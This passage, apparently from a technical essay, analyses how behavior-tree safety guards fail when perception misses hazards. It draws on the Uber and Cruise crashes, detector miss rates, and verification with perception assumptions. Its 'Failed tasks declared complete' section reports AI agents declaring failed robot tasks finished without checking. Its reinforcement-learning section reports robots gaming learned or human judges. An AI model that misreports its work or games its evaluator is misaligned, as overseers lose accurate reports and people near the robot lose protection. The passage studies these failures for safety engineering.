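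The sensors had picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, so the software's error was in a later condition, which a behavior tree might call ObjectEnteringPath?. The software predicted where an object would go from its class and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It then had no record of her movement and often treated her as stationary in the next lane. When her class stayed the same, it predicted that she would travel along that lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

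The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for jaywalking, although it could sometimes predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

The response that this error withheld was ordinary braking. The software limited its own braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the SUV would have needed about 42 metres to stop. It was still about 48 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software classified her as a stationary bicycle outside its path. (This calculation ignores any delay in the brakes.)

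By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly detected the hazard, but two design rules still restricted braking. The first was *action suppression*, a one-second pause in which the software checked the hazard and waited for the human operator to take over. Uber had introduced it out of concern that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The SUV travelled roughly 19 metres during the pause. The second rule allowed maximum braking only if it could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

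The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had relied on her to catch this type of error, and had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfectly working sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked.

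The self-driving software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Investigators could reconstruct the error because the vehicle had stored its classifications and predicted paths along with the video. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object. The software also now brakes as hard as its limits allow, even when braking can only reduce the damage.

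### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then drove off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, leaves questions of vehicle safety to engineers, and the public version of Exponent's analysis is partly redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports into a single timeline.

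After a collision, the car's software had to choose between two protective actions: staying where it was or pulling over out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software classified this impact as coming from the side, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian. As a result, the car pulled over when she needed it to stay still.

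According to Koopman, the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again at 1.83 seconds. Nobody could have intervened in those 0.05 seconds. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over.

The software failed to recognize that somebody was under the car, although a side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. It briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. At the moment of impact, the car's body blocked much of the laser sensors' view of her, which contributed to the software's error about where she was. A mapping error also contributed. According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the software failed to recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane, so it tried to pull over when it had nowhere to go.

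The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and the left front wheel spun. The software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, but it still had not identified a person. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond defects to the limits of what a correctly working system can perceive.

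In a behavior tree, the rule might be a hazard guard, PersonUnderCar?, with StayStopped in its safety branch and PullOver as the alternative. If the guard failed to detect the person, the car would start moving. A clearance guard would permit PullOver only on evidence that the space under and around the car was empty. Koopman proposes something close to this, arguing that the car should at least have needed approval from the remote staff before it moved, because it had recently lost track of a pedestrian in a collision.

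Staying stopped can also cause problems. Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by blocking traffic and emergency crews, and pulling over after a minor bump avoids that. The company changed the software, recalled all 950 driverless systems, and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed the federal investigation with *Automated Driving System* (2025).

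Cruise describes the first impact as unavoidable, but Koopman points to Exponent's calculation that the car would not have touched the pedestrian if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. She entered it 0.78 seconds before the impact, and the software sent its first braking command about half a second later.

### Two federal records from 2026

Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras alone. To protect against the "no data" case, a separate check is supposed to warn the driver when glare or airborne particles impair the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the check did not detect the poor visibility, or the warning came only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle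 ahead or never detected it.

In a behavior tree, the check would be a hazard guard, CameraImpaired?, and the warning would be the response that failed to run when the guard missed the hazard. A designer who adds such a guard to the warehouse tree to handle a dirty lens would also have to allow for its misses. Tesla's analysis suggests that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not reached a final finding and was still requesting data from Tesla in July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

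Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a related problem with its driverless cars at roadworks. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones on six occasions. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software may have failed to recognize the construction zones, or it may have given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second would be an error in the order of the branches, which a better detector would not fix. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the report mentions no collisions. Waymo's update improves recognition, changes the priorities, and makes the car slow down when the software detects that it may be in a construction zone.

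## How often a guard misses a hazard

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy per image. A worker who walks through the warehouse zone appears in dozens of images, and the robot needs to detect the worker at least once, early enough to stop. The useful figure is therefore the miss rate per *encounter*, a continuous episode in which a hazard is present. Accuracy per image does not give that rate because it leaves out how the errors are spread over encounters.

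### From missed images to missed encounters

Suppose a worker is in the zone for 3 seconds, the tree runs at ten ticks a second with a new image for each tick, and the detector misses people in 10 per cent of images. The guard then checks 30 images of the worker. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing the worker in all 30 would be 0.1³⁰, or 1 in 10³⁰. If all 30 images shared one cause of error, so that the detector missed the worker in all of them or none, the probability would be 1 in 10.

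A more realistic case lies between these two. Suppose 2 per cent of encounters are of a kind the detector never recognizes, such as workers hidden behind large cartons, and the errors in the other 98 per cent are independent. The guard then misses about 2 per cent of encounters completely, however many ticks pass. All three cases have the same accuracy per image:

| How the errors fall (10% of images missed in each case) | Worker missed on all 30 ticks | Worker missed on at least one tick |
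|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10³⁰ | 96% |
| Fully shared within an encounter | 10% | 10% |
| 2% of encounters never recognized, the rest independent | 2% | 92% |

The last column matters because a single FAILURE from PersonInZone? releases Stop. If errors were independent, the robot would almost never miss the worker completely, but in most encounters it would start driving and stop again after about a tenth of a second. Filtering the results over several ticks can remove lapses this short.

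*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with such brief errors, in which the detector misses an object in one image but finds it in the images just before and after. Other causes, such as a pallet half hiding a crouching worker or the worker's grey overalls, last as long as the encounter. Sensor errors can also last. In the simulated robot tests that Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built for *RUIBench*, the depth camera's error is fixed for each viewpoint, so looking again from the same place does not average it out. A faster tick rate only repeats such an error more often.

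A test of the guard therefore has to count encounters. If a guard detects the worker in all of 300 independent test encounters, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of such encounters. The test would produce 9,000 images, but treating them as independent trials would make the evidence look 30 times stronger than it is. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a vehicle's perception is safe, requires an explicit formula relating the detector's error rate on single images to the rate of the dangerous event, which is a sequence of errors. This relation can change with the conditions.

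If a guard has 40 encounters a day and an independent 2 per cent chance of completely missing the worker in each, it would miss at least one worker on 55 per cent of days. But the encounters may not be independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026), a framework for simulating factory robots, each job starts from the scene that the last one left, so one outcome can affect the next. In the warehouse, a pallet left at the edge of the zone could hide every worker who passes behind it that day.

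### Detecting the worker in time

A detection that comes too late to stop the robot is as bad as a miss. A robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If a worker enters the zone 4.5 metres ahead, the robot would reach them in 3 seconds and must start braking within 2.25 seconds, so only the first 22 of the 30 ticks are useful.

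If the worker steps out from behind a pallet 1.5 metres ahead, the robot has a quarter of a second, or two ticks, to detect them. Even with independent errors, the guard would miss the worker on both ticks in 1 of every 100 such encounters. At 1 metre, even a perfect detector could not prevent contact.

Road vehicles have the same problem. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through the example of a car stopped in the road ahead. The vehicle's software keeps track of a detected car through short gaps but drops it after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. If a detector misses 10 per cent of images independently, the probability that it misses a given 14 in a row is 1 in 10¹⁴. Such runs could be common if the misses come in long blocks.

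*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of one vehicle following another. Fewer runs ended in a collision when the software detected the vehicle ahead more of the time, but detecting it more than about 75 per cent of the time brought no further improvement. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

Few evaluations report when a detection begins. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) compares the moment a system recognizes roadworks with the moment marked by human annotators. The system's advisory came on too early or too late by a median of 1.3 seconds. The mean was 2.7 seconds because a few errors were very large. Some of the difference may come from the annotators, because the start of a work zone is hard to define. The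 warehouse robot, at its speed, would travel 2 metres during a 1.3-second delay.

### False alarms per hour

A false alarm rate that looks small per tick can also stop the robot often. At ten ticks a second, the tree checks the zone 36,000 times an hour. A false alarm on 0.1 per cent of ticks means 36 false alarms an hour, or nearly two in every three-minute delivery. If workers enter the zone five times an hour, only 5 of the robot's 41 hourly stops would be for a person. To keep false alarms to one per eight-hour shift, the guard would have to raise one on no more than 1 tick in 288,000.

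Staff who watch the robot stop 36 times an hour for nothing have a strong reason to raise the threshold, even though the guard would then miss more workers.

False alarms also cluster. If the detector mistakes a coat on a hook for a person for 2 seconds, it is wrong on 20 ticks but causes only one unnecessary stop. At the same rate of 0.1 per cent per tick, false alarms of this length would stop the robot less than twice an hour. Stops per hour therefore measure the nuisance better than errors per tick.

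A second program that watches for misses can raise many false alarms. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the internal activity of a driving system's object detector and estimates whether the detector has just missed an object. At the setting that caught 95 per cent of the cases with a missed object, the best version also raised an alarm in 76 per cent of the cases without one. At the setting that caught 99 per cent, it raised alarms almost indiscriminately. *TRIM* therefore recommends combining the monitor with other evidence instead of letting it raise alarms alone.

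### A good average with a bad guard in it

Vision-language models now check many conditions at once, and researchers often report one accuracy for all of them. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) also gives the separate figures. The robots in the study learn which conditions matter for their skills, such as "the gripper is empty". OpenAI's GPT-5 proposes these conditions and then judges from camera images whether each one is true, and a planner (not a behavior tree) uses the answers. There was no answer key for conditions GPT-5 had invented, so the researchers checked its answers against the images by hand. They marked a condition as correct for an image only if GPT-5 was right about every object the condition applied to.

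| | One-armed robot | Two-armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 6 | 12 |
| Average accuracy | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Weakest conditions | `gripper_empty` and `holding`, 60% each | `Coated`, 88.3% |
| Effect on planning | These two caused all the failures | This one caused most of the failures |

The checks on the one-armed robot's other four conditions were correct every time. The errors on its two less reliable conditions all involved a sponge, possibly because it was close in colour to the background. The two-armed robot's less reliable condition was whether a knife had peanut butter on it, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the lighting caused the errors.

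In this test, `holding` and `gripper_empty` were almost always wrong at the same time, because GPT-5 failed to detect the sponge in both cases. Although one should be false when the other is true, using `holding` to check `gripper_empty` would have added little protection, because it asks the same model about the same image in different words.

Average accuracy hides a bad guard because it gives every condition the same weight. If nine conditions in a tree are always right and the tenth, PersonInZone?, is right 60 per cent of the time, the average accuracy is 96 per cent. Averaging over images can also hide the problem. If the zone is empty in 99 per cent of the test images, a guard that always returns FAILURE is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every worker. The designer needs the miss rate of the PersonInZone? guard, measured only on encounters in which somebody is present.

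Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored each missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, and each phantom object by how much speed the car would lose. On two large driving datasets, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. A developer could therefore halve the number of errors without removing any critical ones.

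The answer format also affects accuracy. Yang and colleagues found GPT-5 significantly less accurate when they required a fixed format than when it could answer freely. They let it answer freely first, then had it summarize that answer as a list of true conditions. A guard that allows the model only a "yes" or "no" may be less accurate than the published figures for the same model.

### Failed tasks declared complete

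Many trees have a condition that checks whether a task is finished before the robot starts the next one. Bai and colleagues measured how often AI agents get this wrong. They tested Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) on 30 simulated manipulation tasks, such as setting a table or inserting a graphics card. Each agent controlled a robot through software tools and had to decide for itself when it was done. A separate program scored the result from the simulator's records without telling the agent the score.

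Claude Code declared 82.1 per cent of its failed attempts complete, and Codex declared 70.9 per cent of its failed attempts complete. These false declarations made up 26 per cent of all Claude Code's declarations of completion and 22 per cent of Codex's. The first two figures are the miss rates of a clearance guard that relies on the agent's own report. The second two are lower only because most attempts succeeded, and they would rise on harder tasks even if the agents' judgement stayed the same.

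The agents made most of these errors by failing to check the scene rather than by misreading it. Claude Code made 70 per cent of its false declarations without looking again, and Codex made 92 per cent. Bai and colleagues then gave the last images that each agent had received to a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra, with no record of the attempt. It recognized 70 per cent of Claude Code's false declarations and 81 per cent of Codex's, and accepted at least 95 per cent of the true ones. These figures favour the fresh copy, because the comparison leaves out tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune. A separate condition node that examines a new image would probably be a better guard than the agent's own report, but on these figures it would still miss 19 to 30 per cent of the failures that the agent misses.

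Bai and colleagues also added automatic checks, based on the robot's sensors, after each grasp and placement. The checks agreed with 88.6 per cent of 149 human-verified labels. Here too the rates differed, at 97.3 per cent for grasps and 80.0 per cent for placements. The agreement rate counts both misses and false alarms as disagreements, so it does not show how often a check accepts a failed placement.

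The checks did little to stop the agent from declaring failed attempts complete. It did so in 14 of 16 failed attempts without the checks, 13 of 16 when the software reported failed actions to it, and 15 of 20 when the software also retried those actions automatically. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. A check on single actions also cannot detect that the pieces are in the wrong arrangement if the robot carried out every grasp and placement correctly.

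### When the inputs change

A miss rate applies only to the kind of images it was measured on. *Distribution shift* is a change between those images and the ones the detector later receives. Yang and colleagues tested several such changes on GPT-5, keeping the model the same. From a camera position near the objects, it judged all six conditions of the one-armed robot correctly. From farther away, its accuracy on `gripper_empty` and `holding` fell to 80 per cent. When the researchers replaced the objects with others of the same type, its accuracy on whether something was stacked on a plate fell to 73 per cent, partly because it mistook a small plate for a saucer. Each test used only a few scenes, so the figures are rough.

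In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 programs that judge robot behavior. They describe a judge that was eight percentage points less accurate on computer-generated video than on recordings of the same tasks, and conclude that an accuracy figure means little unless the type of input is given with it.

### Training a robot against its own guard

Moving the camera or changing the lighting alters the images by accident, while reinforcement learning can alter them systematically because the robot's choices determine what its camera sees.

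Suppose the warehouse robot learns its routes by trial and reward, and loses one point for every second of delay. It can take a bright aisle, where the guard detects 90 per cent of workers, or a dim one, where it detects 40 per cent. On either route, the robot meets a worker on half of its trips, and it stops for 20 seconds when the guard detects one. The average delay per trip is 9 seconds in the bright aisle and 4 seconds in the dim one. Training therefore favours the dim aisle, and the share of workers that the guard misses rises from 10 to 60 per cent, although the detector has not changed.

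A penalty for collisions can counteract this, but it has to be large. If a worker the guard misses almost always steps aside, so that only 1 miss in 1,000 leads to a collision, the penalty would have to exceed 20,000 points to make the bright aisle the better choice. That equals the penalty for five and a half hours of delay. Training also requires a way to detect collisions that doesn't rely on the guard.

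In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect with a learned success detector. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a vision model that judged from images whether the robot had succeeded. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1 per cent. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the drawer instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

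The effect also appeared on a real arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials before training, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's record, with 120 trials in each condition. The gap between the last two figures is 14 percentage points, but its size is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 25.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, scoring a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 per cent, close to chance. The overall figure was high because at least three-quarters of the failures were easier to recognise, as the robot had made little progress.

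Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that rewards the robot but penalizes it for departing from its initial behavior. If *p*₀ is the initial probability of a course of action and *r* its reward, the probability after training is proportional to

*p*₀ · exp(*r*/*β*),

where a larger *β* means a stronger penalty and so a smaller change. It follows that, under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. On Robometer's scale from 0 to 1, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both of the first two were far above the average, so both increased.

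A few hundred attempts by the untrained robot are enough to check this rule before training. The rule gave the right prediction in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions in advance. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube that stood next to a decoy, and the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the decoy more often after training. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 per cent, and in the other two it eliminated the error.

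For the warehouse robot, the rule gives the same answer as in the two-aisle example. Detecting a worker delays the robot by 20 seconds and missing one causes no delay, so missing a worker gives the higher reward unless the collision penalty outweighs the time saved.

Earlier work described the problem in less detail. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a robot trained on a learned success classifier can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, which the classifier then wrongly labels as successes. The paper's remedy is to have a person label some of those states during training. A human judge can also mistake failure for success. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2017 experiment in which a person watched a simulated robot hand from a single camera angle and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move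 between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

A detector's blind spot affects training only if the robot can reach it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes the same about language models trained on an automatic checker's verdicts. In one study it reviews, the model learned that the checker sometimes accepted an empty answer, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. A warehouse robot that cannot choose its route, speed or camera angle has few ways to find the guard's blind spots.

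The nearest result for a learned safety classifier comes from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026). Its method, FOCAL, uses a learned "hazard critic" to classify actions as safe or unsafe. Among the unsafe actions the trained policy carried out, the critic classified a "non-negligible fraction" as safe. Part of this error may come from what the policy did afterwards, and the measurement does not show whether training made such errors more frequent.

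None of these experiments used a behavior tree, so the claim that training would make a guard such as PersonInZone? less reliable is an inference from related systems. The reinforcement learning studies by Krsmanović and Finkbeiner and by Potteiger and colleagues do use behavior trees, but they evaluate the conditions directly from the simulator's state, so there is no detector to exploit. The wider question is how far a robot can be trained against a learned judge before the judge's scores stop reflecting how well the robot does the task. Wan and colleagues describe this question as "largely undeveloped". *CriticHack*, which appeared a month later, partly answers it for two simulated tasks and one real robot arm.

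## What a correctness proof of the tree assumes about perception

A designer can prove that a behavior tree obeys its safety rule in every state that a model of the tree can reach. The usual tool is a *model checker*, a program that explores all of these states and either confirms that the rule holds or returns a *counterexample*, a sequence of steps that violates it. For the warehouse tree, the proof is about the value on the blackboard, so it still holds when the detector misses a worker and the robot drives towards them.

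### Two properties of the warehouse tree

Designers usually write these properties in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The warehouse rule can mean two different things (the arrow stands for "if … then"):

```
Tree property:    always (person_in_zone = true   →  Stop runs)
World property:   always (a worker is in the zone →  Stop runs)
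```

The tree property is easy to prove because it applies only when `person_in_zone` is true, and in that case `PersonInZone?` returns SUCCESS and the sequence ticks `Stop`.

The detector gave the crouching worker a score of 0.41, so `person_in_zone` was false. The tree property held on that tick, because an if–then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The world property failed. To prove the world property, the designer needs a third statement:

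```
Perception property:   always (a worker is in the zone →  person_in_zone = true)
```

The tree property and the perception property together imply the world property. A model checker can prove the tree property from the tree alone, but it can't prove the perception property that way because the tree contains no information about it.

A delay can also make the perception property fail. *BehaVerify*, whose tool translates behavior trees into input for the model checker nuXmv, assumes that nodes return instantly and that the environment changes only between ticks. If a detector is always right about the image it receives but takes two seconds to answer, the property fails whenever a worker steps into the zone during those two seconds.

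The tree property is still worth proving, because it fails if a programmer swaps the fallback's children or gives the fallback memory. Published trees contain such mistakes too. BehaVerify found a previously unreported violation of battery priority in a drone tree of more than 30 nodes, which its developers had recreated from work on another verification tool.

Other proof methods have the same limit. In *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B*, Tadiello and Troubitsyna (2022) prove properties by logical deduction and give the example of a robot that must stay at least 5 metres from obstacles. That distance is a variable in a model, but a real robot has to estimate it. Their nodes can also have the result UNKNOWN, but this means that the tick has not reached the node yet, not that a sensor reading is uncertain.

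### A pipeline detector and a drone monitor

Aubard, Quijano and colleagues (2024), in *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, applied BehaVerify to a tree with a learned detector. Their vehicle follows a pipeline along the seabed. A neural network searches sonar images for the pipeline, and the tree stores the result on its blackboard for a check node to read.

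The paper's safety property is that the vehicle is holding its position whenever `batteryLow` is 1. Three more properties concern the progress of the mission, and two of those use the variable `pipeLost`. As printed, these two cannot both hold during an inspection, because whenever the vehicle is neither surfacing nor holding its position, one requires `pipeLost` to be 1 and the other requires it to be 0. They were probably meant for separate phases. The paper does not report whether nuXmv confirmed any of the four properties.

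These properties depend on the detector only through `pipeLost`. No variable represents the actual pipeline, so the properties cannot express a detection error. When the vehicle loses the pipeline, it searches until a timer runs out, and the second time this happens it treats the pipeline as followed from end to end. After a long run of missed detections, the vehicle could therefore leave part of the pipeline uninspected without violating any property about `pipeLost`.

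The vehicle's emergency branch reads warnings about the battery and restricted zones, so it does not rely on the network. Aubard and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet covered all sensor malfunctions. Their simulator also cannot produce realistic sonar images, which leaves the detection behavior uncertain.

The second case adds a *runtime monitor*, a small program that checks a property while the robot is running. In the closest earlier work on behavior trees, the tree could not react to a violation. Serbinowska and colleagues let the tree change its action based on the monitor's result, and they verified the tree and monitor together.

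The example is a drone that crosses a grid, normally two squares at a time. A monitor checks whether the next move would end on an obstacle, and if so, the tree moves the drone only one square. nuXmv proved that the drone never enters an obstacle's square. Without the monitor, nuXmv found a counterexample that ends in a crash. A second monitor keeps the drone from moving back and forth forever. Proving this was much harder. It took about 25 minutes on a 9-by-9 grid, and the researchers did not complete the proof for larger grids.

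This model has no detector and therefore no detection errors. The drone has a fixed list of obstacles before takeoff, and the monitor reads the drone's exact position. In the warehouse, a monitor could check that the robot is not moving while `person_in_zone` is true. It would catch a Stop action that failed to brake, but not a worker the detector missed, because it would read the same false value as the tree.

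### Putting the neural network into the proof

More recent work includes the network in the model. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) allows a leaf to use a neural network to choose its status or set a blackboard variable. One of the paper's methods runs the network on every possible input beforehand and gives the model checker a table of the outputs. The table includes the network's mistakes, so the checker can find any that violate a property.

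In their largest table, the network steers a drone using four whole numbers, the coordinates of the drone and its target. Each coordinate has 50 possible values, giving 6.25 million possible inputs. Another example models part of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with networks that take a distance, two angles and two speeds as input. The 2026 version of BehaVerify combines this method with the runtime monitors in one tool.

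These networks receive the positions and speeds in the model, not pictures. A table for a camera would be impossibly large. Even at 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale images, a number with about 24,000 digits. The designer would also need a formula for which of those images show a person. Nobody has one, so developers train detectors on labelled pictures.

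The network's position in the tree also matters. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018) shows that a designer can add learned components to a tree and keep its guarantees of safety and of reaching its goal. If Deliver were a learned controller that drove badly, the warehouse tree would still interrupt it whenever PersonInZone? returned SUCCESS. But errors in a learned PersonInZone? would determine whether that interruption happens.

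### A detector that can give any answer

To represent detection errors, the designer can use one variable for whether a worker is in the zone and another for the detector's output, and let the output take any value on each tick. For the warehouse tree, the model checker finds a one-tick counterexample in which a worker is in the zone, the output is "no person", and Deliver runs. This violates the world property, although the tree property still holds.

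However the tree is arranged, any useful proof needs an assumption about the detector. If the robot ever drives after a given answer from the detector, the model also contains a case in which the detector gives that answer with a worker present. Without an assumption that rules out such cases, only a robot that never drives would satisfy the world property.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate the weakest assumption about perception that is enough to prove the system safe. Their example is an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. A network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's sideways position and heading from a camera image, and the plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. With perfect estimates, the model checker found no violation. They then allowed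 any estimate and worked backwards from the violations to find which estimates the network must avoid.

The resulting assumption tolerates some errors. In the simplest version, position and heading each have three ranges, so there are nine possible estimates. When the plane is in the outermost range on one side and turned in a particular direction, three of the nine estimates are safe. One is correct, and the other two are wrong but lead to the same steering command.

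Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network meets the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose using the assumption for testing, or as a runtime monitor that checks only the network's estimates. Such a monitor can guarantee safety in their model because the plane starts from a known position and each command moves it in a known way. However, the probability that the network violates the assumption approaches 1 as the plane taxis for longer, even with the more accurate of two networks.

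This monitor would not work in the warehouse, where a worker can walk into the zone at any time. A series of "no person" answers could mean either that the zone is empty or that a worker was missed. A monitor that relied only on those answers would have to stop the robot every time to guarantee safety.

### From error rates to a probability

A more practical assumption is that the detector errs at a known rate. A *confusion matrix* is a table of how often a detector gives each answer for each true class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this one for a car approaching a place where a pedestrian may be standing on the pavement:

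| Detector's answer | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: other object | Truth: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

For each position and speed of the car, the method looks up what the controller would do after each answer and assigns that step the answer's probability. This produces a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that an LTL property holds.

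In one case, the car starts at its top speed and has just enough room to stop in front of the pedestrian if it slows down at every step. Both "pedestrian" and "other object" make it slow down, but the last step requires "pedestrian". The probability of stopping correctly is therefore

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

A detector that recognizes a pedestrian two-thirds of the time gives the car about a 9 per cent chance of stopping where it should. The paper prints this figure as 0.895, which appears to be a misplaced decimal point. Cars that start more slowly do better because they have more opportunities to recover from an error.

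*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses confusion matrices to search for a controller that meets a required probability. In the paper's example, a robot travels between waypoints and must finish without a collision at least 90 per cent of the time. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether another moving agent is on a collision course, and the robot either waits or proceeds.

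In tests, the network recognized 91 per cent of collision courses and 78 per cent of safe ones. The model assumes that another agent is nearby 80 per cent of the time, and on a collision course in a quarter of those cases. With these figures, a robot that never waited would have a 20 per cent chance of a collision at each waypoint. If it waited after every warning and then checked again, the chance would be about 3 per cent.

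The researchers also designed controllers as if the network were always right, and the results differed from the predictions made under that assumption. They proved that if no controller can meet the requirements with perfect perception, none can meet them with the network. A designer can therefore check a design with perfect perception first and reject it if it fails.

### Testing the assumption of independent, stable errors

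Both calculations treat each check as a new, independent draw with fixed error rates. Suppose the warehouse robot creeps forward one floor tile each time Deliver runs, and a worker stands three tiles ahead for ten checks. A correct answer holds the robot in place for one check, while a miss moves it one tile closer, so the third miss brings it to the worker. If the detector misses the worker in 10 per cent of checks independently, the probability of at least three misses is

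1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ − 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.07.

Now suppose the miss rate is 5 per cent in good light and 30 per cent in dim light, and one encounter in five happens in dim light. The average is still 10 per cent, so the confusion matrix is the same, but the probability of reaching the worker nearly doubles. A third possibility is that the detector misses the worker either in every check or in none:

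| How the misses fall (10% on average) | Robot reaches the worker | Stop runs on all ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, same rate everywhere | 7% | 35% |
| 5% in good light, 30% in dim light | 13% | 48% |
| All ten checks or none | 10% | 90% |

In this example, assuming independence makes a collision look less likely than it is in the other two cases, but it also makes Stop look less reliable. Whether the independent calculation gives a cautious estimate therefore depends on which property the designer is checking.

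*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with part of this problem by building a separate perception model for each environmental condition. For the warehouse, this would replace the average of 13 per cent with about 1 per cent in good light and 62 per cent in dim light. Errors could still recur from tick to tick for other reasons, such as a carton that hides the worker throughout the encounter.

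The rates in the matrix are also estimates from a limited number of test images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticizes several earlier methods for giving no guarantee that accounts for sample size.

Even a large test only helps if its conditions resemble those in which the robot works. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in snow, where their guarantee would no longer apply. They suggest monitoring for such changes and repeating the design process with new data. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) develops such monitoring, which checks the perception network over a moving window of time. To measure a rise in missed workers, the warehouse robot would need another source of information about who was in the zone.

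## Setting the confidence threshold

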